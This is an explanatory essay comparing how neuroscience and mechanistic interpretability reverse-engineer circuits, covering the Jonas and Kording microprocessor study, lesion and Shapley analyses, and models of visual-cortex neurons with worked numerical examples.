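# What neuroscience's attempts to reverse-engineer circuits teach the interpretability of neural networks

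## How circuits are studied in brains and in artificial networks

A neural circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. In an animal, the components are nerve cells, and neuroscientists have spent decades working out how these circuits produce vision, movement and memory. In an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, the components are numbers in a computer's memory. Since about 2020, researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability have tried to explain those circuits too, using many of the same methods. The big difference is that a neuroscientist can observe only a small part of a living brain for a limited time, while an interpretability researcher can read every number in the network and rerun it as often as needed.

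### Neurons and the ways of studying them

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to the neuron's synapses, its junctions with other cells. The spike moves a receiving neuron towards its threshold if the synapse is excitatory and away from it if the synapse is inhibitory. Each neuron combines many of these signals, and a human brain has more than eighty billion neurons. A neuron's spikes look much alike, so researchers usually summarise its activity as a firing rate, the number of spikes per second.

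The most direct way to observe spikes is to put an electrode close to the cell. Older arrays had between 4 and 64 recording sites. The Neuropixels probes that thousands of laboratories now use have 384 channels, and Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe a version with four times as many in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*. They placed two of these probes in the brain of a mouse as it licked along a row of positions for water, and recorded about 1,140 neurons at once in an average session. This is a very large recording for the field, but it covers only about one in 60,000 of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain.

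Imaging covers more cells but is slower. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, so researchers give neurons a fluorescent protein that brightens with calcium and film them through a microscope. The review *Multiregion neuronal activity* puts the upper end at around a million neurons, but at that scale imaging captures only about two pictures a second, far too few to separate one spike from the next. Functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, covers the whole brain but cannot resolve single cells. Recordings also sample neurons unevenly. Gao (2026), in *Grand challenges for systems neuroscience*, points out that optical methods favour the upper layers of the brain and that electrodes tend to miss small neurons.

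Recordings often produce a tuning curve, which plots a neuron's average response against one property of the stimulus or behaviour, such as the angle of a bar on a screen. A tuning curve shows only a correlation, so researchers have to interfere with the neuron to find out whether it matters for anything. They can destroy tissue (a lesion), switch cells off for a while (silencing), or drive them artificially (stimulation). Optogenetics allows both silencing and stimulation by using light to turn neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein off or on. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026) used shaped light to activate chosen groups of 3 to 20 cells in one visual area of the mouse while they filmed thousands of neurons in that area and others. A classifier using only the cells outside the stimulated area identified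 which of two patterns the researchers had triggered with 65% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Control over the targeted cells is still imperfect, and in one test only 70% of them responded significantly.

Neuroscientists also map the brain's wiring. A connectome shows which neurons connect to which by synapses, and usually how many synapses each connection has. To make one, a team cuts a brain into extremely thin slices, photographs them with an electron microscope, and uses AI and human proofreaders to trace each cell from slice to slice. Mapping the 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's central nervous system took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). In mammals, connectomes cover only parts of the brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of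 mouse visual cortex* combines wiring with activity. The team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in an awake mouse watching visual stimuli, then reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses from the same tissue, though they proofread only a subset of the neurons.

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay by a researcher of artificial networks, points out that even a complete map of connections lacks their weights, meaning whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly.

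### Units, weights and activations

In an artificial network those weights are simply there to read. The network consists of units arranged in layers, and on any given input each unit takes a value, its activation. A common type of unit multiplies each activation in the layer before it by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

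activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of an image, and the last layer produces the answer.

Training starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, and repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, a network needs explaining even though people built it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

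A unit in an artificial network outputs a number rather than spikes, and it can excite some of its targets while inhibiting others, which neurons mostly do not do. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that such differences matter less than one would think. Models made of only units and weights, plus a few biological facts such as that firing rates cannot be negative and spikes use energy, already predict the tuning of some single neurons in the brain. They think most of the remaining detail supports the brain's algorithms without determining which ones it uses. They also admit that this thesis is far from proven and that vision is among the hard cases, because its algorithm is unknown and often its task is too.

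Interpretability researchers describe a unit by the features they say it represents. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve, a dog's head or the subject of a sentence. Researchers also say that directions in activation space (weighted combinations of units) represent features. Three of their methods recur throughout the comparison with neuroscience.

Ablation in an artificial network is the counterpart of a lesion in a brain. The researcher replaces an activation with zero, an average or another fixed value and looks at what goes wrong. Engineers have long removed parts of their systems to check how much each contributes to performance. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) distinguishes this practice from neuroscientists' use of ablation to find out what a part is for.

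Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another, for instance between runs on two slightly different sentences, to see how the output changes. Neuroscience has no method quite as clean, and the holographic stimulation of Abdeladim and colleagues comes closest.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to interpret networks in which units have no single meaning. One unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of the network being studied as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature will mean one thing. The idea comes from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to model the visual cortex, and researchers have since applied it to biology again. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic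 Interpretability*, describes a related network that splits the responses of dopamine neurons into one part for the value of an event and another for how much it stands out. Ba also asks whether the components this network finds are the true ones. The same question applies to artificial networks. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that the features a sparse autoencoder finds are not the only possible decomposition of the activity.

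### What it would mean to understand a circuit

Researchers can easily collect results with all of these methods without agreeing on what would count as an explanation. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) uses the example of the one-bit adder, a very small circuit found in every computer chip. It takes two binary digits and returns a result digit and a carry. In binary, one plus one is written 10, so the result is 0 and the carry is 1. Transistors form logic gates, and a few gates form the adder. One part of the adder sets the carry to 1 when both inputs are 1, and another sets the result to 1 when exactly one input is 1.

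An artificial network can do the same job with two units between input and output. Call the inputs x and y, and let

h₁ = max(0, x + y)

h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1)

carry = h₂

result = h₁ − 2h₂

| x | y | h₁ | h₂ | carry | result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who does not know these equations could record the units and find that h₂ is active only for 1 + 1. Ablating h₂, by fixing it at zero, leaves the other three sums correct, but 1 + 1 now gives a carry of 0 and a result of 2. The equations show that h₂ registers that the count has reached two, which turns the carry on and returns the result to zero. The researcher might naturally call it "the one-plus-one unit", a label that correctly describes when the unit matters but omits almost all of what it does. In patching, the researcher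 copies the value of h₂ from the run on 1 + 1 into the run on 1 + 0. The carry flips to 1, so it evidently depends on h₂, but the result becomes −1, a value the undisturbed circuit never produces.

A good test of whether this researcher understands the adder is whether they can predict what it will do after a change. Predicting the outputs of the unchanged adder is not enough, because the x, y, carry and result columns of the table do that perfectly and would do it just as well for the chip. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* defends this standard, arguing that someone who understands a mechanism should be able to say how the computation would differ if its parts were different, and to alter the parts so that the system gives output B where it used to give A. In the adder, changing the weight −2 to −1 should make 1 + 1 return a result of 1 and leave the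 other three sums unchanged, and it does.

Another standard for understanding a system is being able to repair it, which goes back to the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. In Brown's retelling, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), an engineer traces the components and draws a circuit diagram, while the biologist gets a hundred radios, snips one transistor out of each, and reports that the radio makes a statistically significant buzzing noise. Jonas and Kording add that a researcher understands a single part when they can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them so exactly that a synthetic part could replace it.

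The vision scientist David Marr gave the most complete answer when he and Tomaso Poggio separated three levels of explanation. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the steps it takes, and the implementation level is how physical parts carry out those steps. The chip and the little network solve the same problem with different algorithms. The network counts the ones and subtracts two when the count reaches two, while the chip checks two logical conditions without counting. Someone with access only to inputs and outputs could not tell which of the two they had. Identifiability is the question of whether the available data and experiments single out one explanation among the candidates, and here the answer depends on access to the system's internals.

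*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides interpretability into two phases. The researcher first looks for the smallest set of connections that keeps the behaviour unchanged when everything else is ablated, a search that is intractable if done naively in a large network. The researcher then interprets what this set computes and how. For the adder, the first phase would produce a list of units and weights, with no description of counting or carrying.

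### A comparison made from the start

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched the study of circuits in artificial networks, presents it as an approach inspired by neuroscience and cell biology, in which researchers would spend thousands of hours tracing individual units and their connections. Their main example was a family of units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. Of the seven kinds of evidence they offered, three were classic methods of visual neuroscience: finding the natural images that excite a unit most, testing it with artificial images, and measuring its tuning. Three others relied on the weights, which neuroscientists could not have read off a brain in this way. In one of these, the team set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it worked, and got units that behaved much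 like the originals, so the account passed the replacement test on a small circuit. They also thanked neuroscientists, including Brian Wandell, who had pressed them about tuning curves in 2019, for pointing out weaknesses in their methods.

Interpretability has modelled itself on software as well as neuroscience. The guiding analogy in Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* is that a network's weights are like a compiled program whose source code is lost. But interpretability's methods overlap widely with those of neuroscience, and some of this overlap predates the 2020 essay. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether particular information can be read from a layer's activations, is essentially the same technique that brain-imaging researchers call multi-voxel pattern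 analysis. According to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, interpretability researchers often reinvent the neuroscience tools they do not borrow.

Neuroscientists have had these tools for a long time and still cannot say how most circuits compute. Jonas and Kording describe a popular explanation within the field, that neuroscience mainly lacks data and that bigger and richer recordings will bring insight. Recordings have grown enormously since, yet Gao considers interpreting them perhaps the most critical challenge left, and Ba finds a mechanistic theory of intelligent behaviour as elusive as before. If missing data was the problem, the same methods should work far better on artificial networks, where nothing is hidden. If the problem lay in the methods, or in what people infer from them, it should recur in artificial networks, as it did when Jonas and Kording tried the methods on a fully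 known computer chip.

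## Testing neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor

One way to check a method is to try it on a problem whose solution is known. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) applied this idea to biology. Lazebnik worked on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers in the field were publishing about 10,000 papers a year, but the more facts they collected, the less they seemed to understand their subject. To see whether the way biologists approach problems was at fault, Lazebnik imagined them studying a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components, roughly as many as there are molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway in a cell.

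The imaginary biologists buy a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and then remove them one at a time. A postdoc finds that removing one wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which the biologists name the Most Important Component. A graduate student then shows that some radios play without this object but need another one, made of graphite. The two camps argue until somebody finds a switch that determines which object a radio needs. All of these findings are true, and they would help with some repairs, since a burnt-out part looks different from its counterpart in a working radio. They would not help if several parts were badly tuned, because the biologists couldn't tell how a part is tuned from its appearance or connections. An engineer could still fix that radio. Lazebnik attributed the difference to the language each field uses.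 An engineer's circuit diagram gives the quantities that determine how each part behaves, while a biologist's diagram of arrows allows very few predictions.

Brown told a similar story about neuroscientists and a computer. One of them lowers an electrode into the processor's arithmetic circuits, finds a spot that responds to certain numbers, and concludes that it must be a number representation area. Both stories are satire with invented findings, but Jonas and Kording actually ran the analyses. They wanted to get around a problem that Jonas describes in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*. Nobody can test the algorithms for analysing huge brain recordings because the recordings do not exist yet, and without those tests nobody knows whether the recordings will be useful.

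### The chip and its correct explanation

They chose the MOS 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had already mapped it, much as a connectomics team maps a brain. The group dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes, and traced the wires and 3,510 transistors, partly with software and partly by hand. It inferred another 1,018 transistors, which the photographs did not show, from the rest of the circuit. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between the other two. A simulator that uses this map gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor at every step, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

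Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the joystick hardware.

Electrical engineering students learn how such a processor works. It reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers. The decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts of the chip on and off. The numbers sit in registers, small stores that hold one byte each. The arithmetic logic unit adds the numbers using one-bit adders made of gates and transistors. The result goes to a register or back to memory, and the processor reads the next instruction. Most of this explanation does not mention individual transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether neuroscience's methods would lead researchers towards it.

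### Wiring and lesions

Jonas and Kording started with a complete wiring diagram, which is what connectomics projects hope to produce. To the area around three registers, they applied an algorithm they had published in 2015 that sorts components into types by what they connect to and at what distance. One type contained transistors that store a value in time with the chip's clock. Two more contained mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled the flow of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. These groups are sensible, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The algorithm had picked up a mixture of local and global circuitry, and the descriptions of what each group does came from Jonas and Kording, who knew the chip.

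The wiring diagram was far more useful for simulation. Together with the rule for how a transistor responds to its inputs, it was enough to simulate the whole chip. Brain connectomes don't include such a rule for each neuron. But a simulation only reproduces what the chip does and doesn't explain how the chip computes.

For the lesions, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. In 1,565 cases all three games started, and in 1,560 cases none did. Another 200 transistors stopped two of the games and 186 stopped only one. (The four figures add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

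Removing some of those 186 transistors stopped only Donkey Kong, but nobody designed any part of the chip for that game. The transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, and Donkey Kong's opening instructions probably used a circuit that the other two games did not need. Calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would confuse when a part matters with what it does, as the label "the one-plus-one unit" did in the small adding network. Jonas and Kording expected that the finding would not carry over to other games. They thought they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step, because then only that operation could have failed.

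### Recordings

Jonas and Kording treated the chip's activity like a brain's by counting each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike. They then made tuning curves by plotting each transistor's recent spike rate during Space Invaders against the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a single preferred brightness, as many neurons in visual areas have a preferred stimulus, and others had more complicated curves. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five transistors they showed directly set the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the image on the screen and the chip's activity differ between stages of the game. An accurate tuning curve would therefore have misled a researcher who did not know the chip about what the transistor does.

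The analysis of correlations went wrong in another way. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the transistors act independently. If they did, shuffling the data to destroy any coordination between them would not change how many spike together. Jonas and Kording found that it made a large difference. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong collective ones in populations of neurons, and they often hope to learn from it how the neurons interact. But the chip's parts interact in a very simple way and still produce this pattern, so it does little to narrow down the mechanism.

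Brain researchers also average activity over whole regions, with functional MRI or with electrodes that pick up the combined signal of many cells. The chip's regional averages resembled brain signals. Their power fell off with frequency roughly as a power law, and particular regions had their own rhythms. Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper frequency peaks. Neuroscientists have taken such power laws as a sign that the brain stays near a critical point between order and disorder, and such rhythms as a clue to how regions communicate, but the chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation.

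From these regional signals they tried to work out which parts of the chip influence which. Granger causality compares two predictions of a signal Y:

Yₜ predicted from Yₜ₋₁, Yₜ₋₂, …

Yₜ predicted from Yₜ₋₁, Yₜ₋₂, … and Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ₋₂, …

X "Granger-causes" Y if adding the past of X improves a prediction of Y made from Y's own past. Jonas and Kording used a version that also takes the other recorded regions into account. It correctly showed the decoder influencing the status bits (which record facts about the latest result) and the registers influencing the accumulator, the register that collects the results of arithmetic. It also wrongly showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently in Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall. Of all the methods, this one came closest to the engineer's block diagram, but someone without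 the diagram could not have told the correct arrows from the false ones. Even a correct arrow from the registers to the accumulator doesn't show that the chip is adding.

The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors together. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates a large table of activity X as a product of two smaller ones:

X ≈ WH

Non-negative matrix factorization describes each transistor's activity as a sum of a few shared time courses, with weights that cannot be negative. Sparse autoencoders also describe activity as a sum of components, but with a much larger dictionary. Jonas and Kording chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two components followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

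The clock and the read-write signal are important parts of the chip, but they are involved in practically everything it does, so we learn almost nothing about how it processes information from finding them. A neuroscientist would be pleased with such a result from a brain, and would usually conclude that the variables matter to the brain. Jonas and Kording could also recognise the two signals because they had a list of 25 candidates, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

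### Objections to the experiment

Jonas and Kording had complete recordings, a complete wiring diagram and the freedom to run any experiment they liked, but their analyses still did not lead them to the engineer's explanation. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because they already had all of it. Interpretability researchers have almost the same access to artificial networks, so they cannot count on access alone to explain them. The study is weaker evidence about what experiments can reveal, because Jonas and Kording tried very few of those open to them. They ran three games, damaged one transistor at a time and did not use stimulation to map what any part does. They were careful to conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but would not do so with their current approaches.

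The work divided neuroscientists from the beginning. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some of the audience at an early presentation said they'd had the same idea ten years earlier, and others accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the paper expressed what most thoughtful people in the field believed but had not said aloud. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Unlike the chip, which a small team designed and which responds the same way every time, the brain evolved, varies, rewires itself as it learns, and has spare circuits that can take over when others fail. Sejnowski also said that in the brain "the software is the hardware", whereas the chip can run any program.

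Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from processors to brains requires caution. They reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small and deterministic, has one kind of component and can be manipulated in any way. The spare circuits Sejnowski mentions would make single lesions harder to interpret, because removing an important part may cause no deficit if another takes over. Sejnowski's point about software is stronger. If the program is separate from the chip, we shouldn't expect a transistor to be specific to one game, whereas a group of neurons might specialise in one behaviour. The lesion result therefore exaggerates how misleading lesions in brains are likely to be. The software point matters much less for the tuning curves, where the mistake was to infer a part's role from a correlation, because that inference is no safer in a brain.

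The data also left out much of what the chip can do, because it was only starting up three games that nobody played. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that this limited what the matrix factorization could find. They suggest that researchers might later run simpler programs on the chip to separate its computations, and note that neuroscientists cannot yet do the same with animals. Interpretability researchers do not face this limit, because they can choose every input to an artificial network.

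Other critics think a whole field would do better than two people applying standard tools. Jonas and Kording themselves call their study a check of the "naïve use" of these tools. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that researchers working for decades, with specialised tools and theories, might well succeed with the brain where this attempt on a chip had failed. He compared neuroscience to astronomy before Newton, when observers had plenty of data on the planets but could not explain why they moved as they did. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that if they had not known that processors contain adders, they could have learned what to search for from a theory that predicted them. But they thereby also concede that their analyses alone did not suggest the idea of an adder.

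The strongest objection is that Jonas and Kording left out some important experiments. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, points to a 2018 study by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues, who recorded nearly every neuron in a larval zebrafish and stimulated small groups of them to see which others responded. Benster suggests that one could do something similar on a chip, first setting the voltages on a single transistor to learn its rule. Doing the same to a handful of transistors would reveal the logic gates, and doing it to a small circuit would reveal an adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, these results might produce the engineer's explanation of the chip. This is a thought experiment, but nothing in Jonas and Kording's results counts against it. However, it requires knowing where one module ends and the next begins. Engineers know this for the chip, but Benster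 doubts that anyone knows it for the brain, or even that the brain has such modules.

### Trained networks as test beds

Several of Sejnowski's objections don't apply to an artificial network, because nobody designs its weights and it has no program separate from them. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) repeated the lesion experiment on a 19-unit network that an evolutionary algorithm had shaped to play Space Invaders. The network played the game, though not well, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people.

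Removing one unit at a time suggested that the unit for "no action" hardly mattered. But when Fakhar and Hilgetag cut one connection at a time, the most damaging cut was to this unit's connection to itself. By tracing the wiring, they found that this connection inhibits the unit, counteracting an input that excites it. Without the inhibition, the unit becomes overactive, and the agent stands still and gets shot. Removing the whole unit prevents this, and so does cutting the exciting input along with the self-connection. Neuroscientists call this kind of recovery, in which further damage reverses a deficit, the Sprague effect, which was first described in cats.

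A simplified version shows why single lesions miss the input. Let normal play score 1 and standing still score 0:

| Loop | Exciting input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 |
| cut | intact | 0 |
| intact | cut | 1 |
| cut | cut | 1 |

Cutting only the input changes nothing, so the input seems irrelevant. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among those who produced it. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that part is restored, taken over all possible orders of restoring the parts. Restoring the loop first changes nothing, and restoring it after the input raises the score from 0 to 1, so the loop's value is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Restoring the input first lowers the score from 1 to 0, and restoring it after the loop changes nothing, so the input's value is (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5. In the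 full network too, the loop had the highest value of any connection, and the input had a large negative value.

The method takes a lot of computation. Even 19 units can be lesioned in more than 500,000 combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag worked from a sample of 1,000 random orders. They also stress that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. They used the combined lesions to decide where to look, then found the mechanism by examining the wiring and activity there.

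*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes doing this kind of work systematically, by applying many of neuroscience's tools to many trained networks. These networks resemble brains more than a microprocessor does, because their units also add up weighted inputs and they learn their tasks. Unlike the 6502, they have no known correct explanation. Lindsay considers this an advantage because researchers who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing, and because handmade test data favours the simple mechanisms people already have in mind.

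Lindsay proposes grading tools through further experiments rather than against a known answer. A tool gets the lowest grade if it gives no interpretable result, and the next lowest if it gives an intuition too vague to act on. It gets a higher grade if it suggests a definite experiment, and the highest if that experiment comes out as predicted. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits despite visual noise, and an analysis splits its activity into components for the digit and components for the noise. Removing the noise components should then improve the classification. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the tools and networks in advance and to publish every outcome, including failed analyses.

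This standard is easier to apply than Jonas and Kording's, but also easier to meet. Someone who called h₂ in the little adding network "the one-plus-one unit" would predict that ablating it spoils only 1 + 1. The experiment would confirm this and the tool would get the top grade, although the label doesn't describe counting or carrying. Researchers still need systems with a known answer to catch explanations that are correct but leave out the computation. They can also use the chip to test methods that they can't test on most artificial networks, which have no natural counterpart to the brain's oscillations or its regional electrical signals.

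In 2023 Lindsay and David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, argued again for such tests in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, mainly as a way to learn about the tools themselves. Lindsay cites earlier results of this kind from 2019 work on recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. That work found that the geometry of a network's activity, which neuroscientists often use to compare systems, partly reflected properties unrelated to the network's function. Features of how the activity changed over time were a more consistent guide to the computation.

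Other studies examined how sharply single units respond to particular stimuli. Sharp tuning mattered much less for a network's performance than neuroscientists' attention to it would suggest, and was sometimes associated with worse performance. Lindsay's team found units in an image network that responded only when certain objects were present, according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*. The team then traced the flow of information through the network and found that these units had nothing to do with its overall ability to identify objects.

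## Recording single neurons: feature detectors and unexplained responses in visual cortex

Sharply tuned units attract attention partly because neurons of this kind led to one of neuroscience's most celebrated discoveries. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel moved bars and spots of light across a screen while recording single neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats. V1 receives signals from the eyes through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN). In 1962 they described two kinds of cell. A simple cell has a receptive field (the patch of the visual field that affects its firing) with elongated ON regions, where light excites the cell, and OFF regions, where darkness does. It fires when a bar or edge has the right angle and position. A complex cell is just as selective for angle, but it responds to a light or dark bar almost anywhere in its receptive field.

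Hubel and Wiesel proposed that simple cells combine the outputs of LGN cells whose receptive fields lie in a row, and that complex cells combine the outputs of simple cells. This made it easy to see the visual cortex as a set of feature detectors that respond to edges at the lower levels and to whole objects at the higher ones. Hu and colleagues recount that researchers in the late 1960s and early 1970s tried to explain object recognition with "gnostic" cells, each representing one familiar thing, and with cells that respond to faces.

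### The standard model of a V1 neuron

Researchers eventually expressed this picture as a set of equations. Carandini, Demb and colleagues tested these equations in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (2005). By their demanding standard, we know what the visual system does once we can predict its response to any stimulus, including natural scenes.

For a simple cell, the model starts with a linear filter. It multiplies the brightness s of each pixel by a weight k, positive in ON regions and negative in OFF regions, and adds up the results:

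u = k₁s₁ + k₂s₂ + …

Next comes a nonlinearity. Firing rates cannot be negative, so the model sets negative totals to zero and squares the rest:

e = max(0, u)²

Up to this point the model is nearly the same as a unit in an artificial network. The last step, normalization, divides the result by the summed activity of neurons that respond to the same part of the image, plus a constant c:

r = e / (c + e₁ + e₂ + …)

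Normalization explains two effects that a filter alone cannot. Doubling the contrast of an image quadruples every e, so once the sum is much larger than c, the response levels off, as it does in real cells. A pattern that evokes no response from a cell by itself can still weaken that cell's response to a bar, because the pattern drives the cell's neighbours.

The model of a complex cell uses two filters, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle from the other, and adds the squares of their outputs, u₁² + u₂². Suppose a light bar gives outputs of 2 and 0 in one position, and 0 and 2 slightly further along. The sum is 4 in both positions. A dark bar flips the signs of the outputs, so the sum is still 4.

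Researchers can estimate a simple cell's filter by showing random flickering pixels and averaging the images that came just before each spike. For complex cells, the light and dark images cancel out in the average, so researchers look for patterns whose strength varies unusually before spikes. In most complex cells of the cat, researchers found two such patterns about a quarter of a cycle apart, as the model requires. Monkey cells often had more than two.

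### Explained variance and its correction for noise

To judge such a model, researchers fit it to part of the data and use it to predict the rest. The usual score is

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (variance of the responses)

The trouble is that a neuron's response to the same picture changes from one showing to the next. Take a neuron that fires each of two spike counts half of the time:

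| Picture | Spike counts | Average | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 or 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 6 or 10 | 8 | 7 |

The responses vary around an overall average of 6 with a variance of 8. The model's squared errors are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5, so it explains 1 − 5/8 = 37.5% of the variance. But even a perfect model, which would predict 4 and 8, has a mean squared error of 4 and explains only 50%. That 50% is the explainable variance, and the corrected score is the share of it that the model captures:

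corrected explained variance = 37.5% / 50% = 75%

Researchers have to estimate the explainable variance from a limited number of repeated showings. In *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, Pospisil and Bair (2021) found that some corrections in use substantially overestimate how well a model fits.

Many studies report a correlation between prediction and response instead. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* corrects this correlation by dividing it by the square root of the correlation between responses to repeated showings. It uses the square root because noise affects both sets of responses when researchers compare two showings, but only one when they compare a showing with a model's prediction. Squaring the corrected correlation gives roughly the share of explainable variance that the model explains, but this measure is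 more lenient because correlation ignores scale. The model in the table would get a perfect corrected correlation of 1, although it predicts only half of the true difference between the pictures.

### The missing 85%

Models of V1 predicted neurons' responses poorly under natural conditions. Jack Gallant's group showed monkeys movies that simulated what a neuron would receive as the animal looked around a scene. Their model explained about 20% of the total variance in the responses, and a related model explained about 40% of the explainable variance. Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who had developed sparse coding, argued in 2005 that the field understood even less of V1 than this, because the 40% applied only to the neurons people had chosen to record.

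Researchers searching for neurons with a single electrode tend to record those that produce large, frequent spikes and respond to bars. Yet estimates of the brain's energy use suggest that neurons in primate cortex average less than one spike a second, far below the rates in many published recordings. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen estimated that researchers missed 5–10% of neurons because their spikes were small, another 5–10% because they did not seem to respond to visual stimuli, and 50–60% because they rarely fired. Allowing for overlap, that left about 40% of the population adequately sampled, a figure Olshausen considered generous.

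The stimuli were biased too. If a cell is linear, its responses to spots or gratings determine its response to everything else, but this does not hold for a nonlinear cell. No one can test every image either, since even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has more than 10¹⁰⁰ versions. So Olshausen and Field wanted experiments to use natural scenes. They also thought that theories had shaped what researchers found. The division into simple and complex cells might partly reflect how people measured them. Computer vision researchers had also failed to extract even the outline of an object with filters like these cells. Less than 5% of the excitatory input to V1's main input layer comes from the LGN, so a model that takes only the image as input leaves out most of what drives the cell.

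Their estimate multiplies the share of neurons sampled by the share of variance explained:

0.4 × (0.3 to 0.4) = 0.12 to 0.16

This leaves about 85% of V1's function unexplained. The figure is best taken as a rough provocation, because neurons that nobody has recorded count as not understood at all. If these quiet neurons turned out to behave like the recorded ones, the share understood would be 30–40%. The way the models failed is better evidence that something basic was missing. In the LGN, a linear model predicted nearly every burst of firing, and its errors were mostly in the size of the bursts. In V1, the models missed many bursts completely and predicted others that didn't occur.

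Some of Olshausen's co-authors on the 2005 review were more optimistic. David Tolhurst described a ferret simple cell whose averaged responses to 500 photographs had a correlation of 0.73 with the predictions of a purely linear filter. It was the best-predicted cell in its study, but Tolhurst argued that the errors were not very surprising. The filter was right about what kind of border would drive the cell, and known nonlinearities could plausibly account for the rest. Yang Dan reported that models of complex cells predicted a cell's preferred angle to within about 4 degrees, although for most cells their predictions for natural images were far less accurate than noise in the responses would allow. The two sides mostly agreed about the data, and they agreed that nobody had yet combined all the known mechanisms in one model and tested it on natural movies. They disagreed about whether getting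 the right kind of feature counts as understanding when the model cannot predict individual responses.

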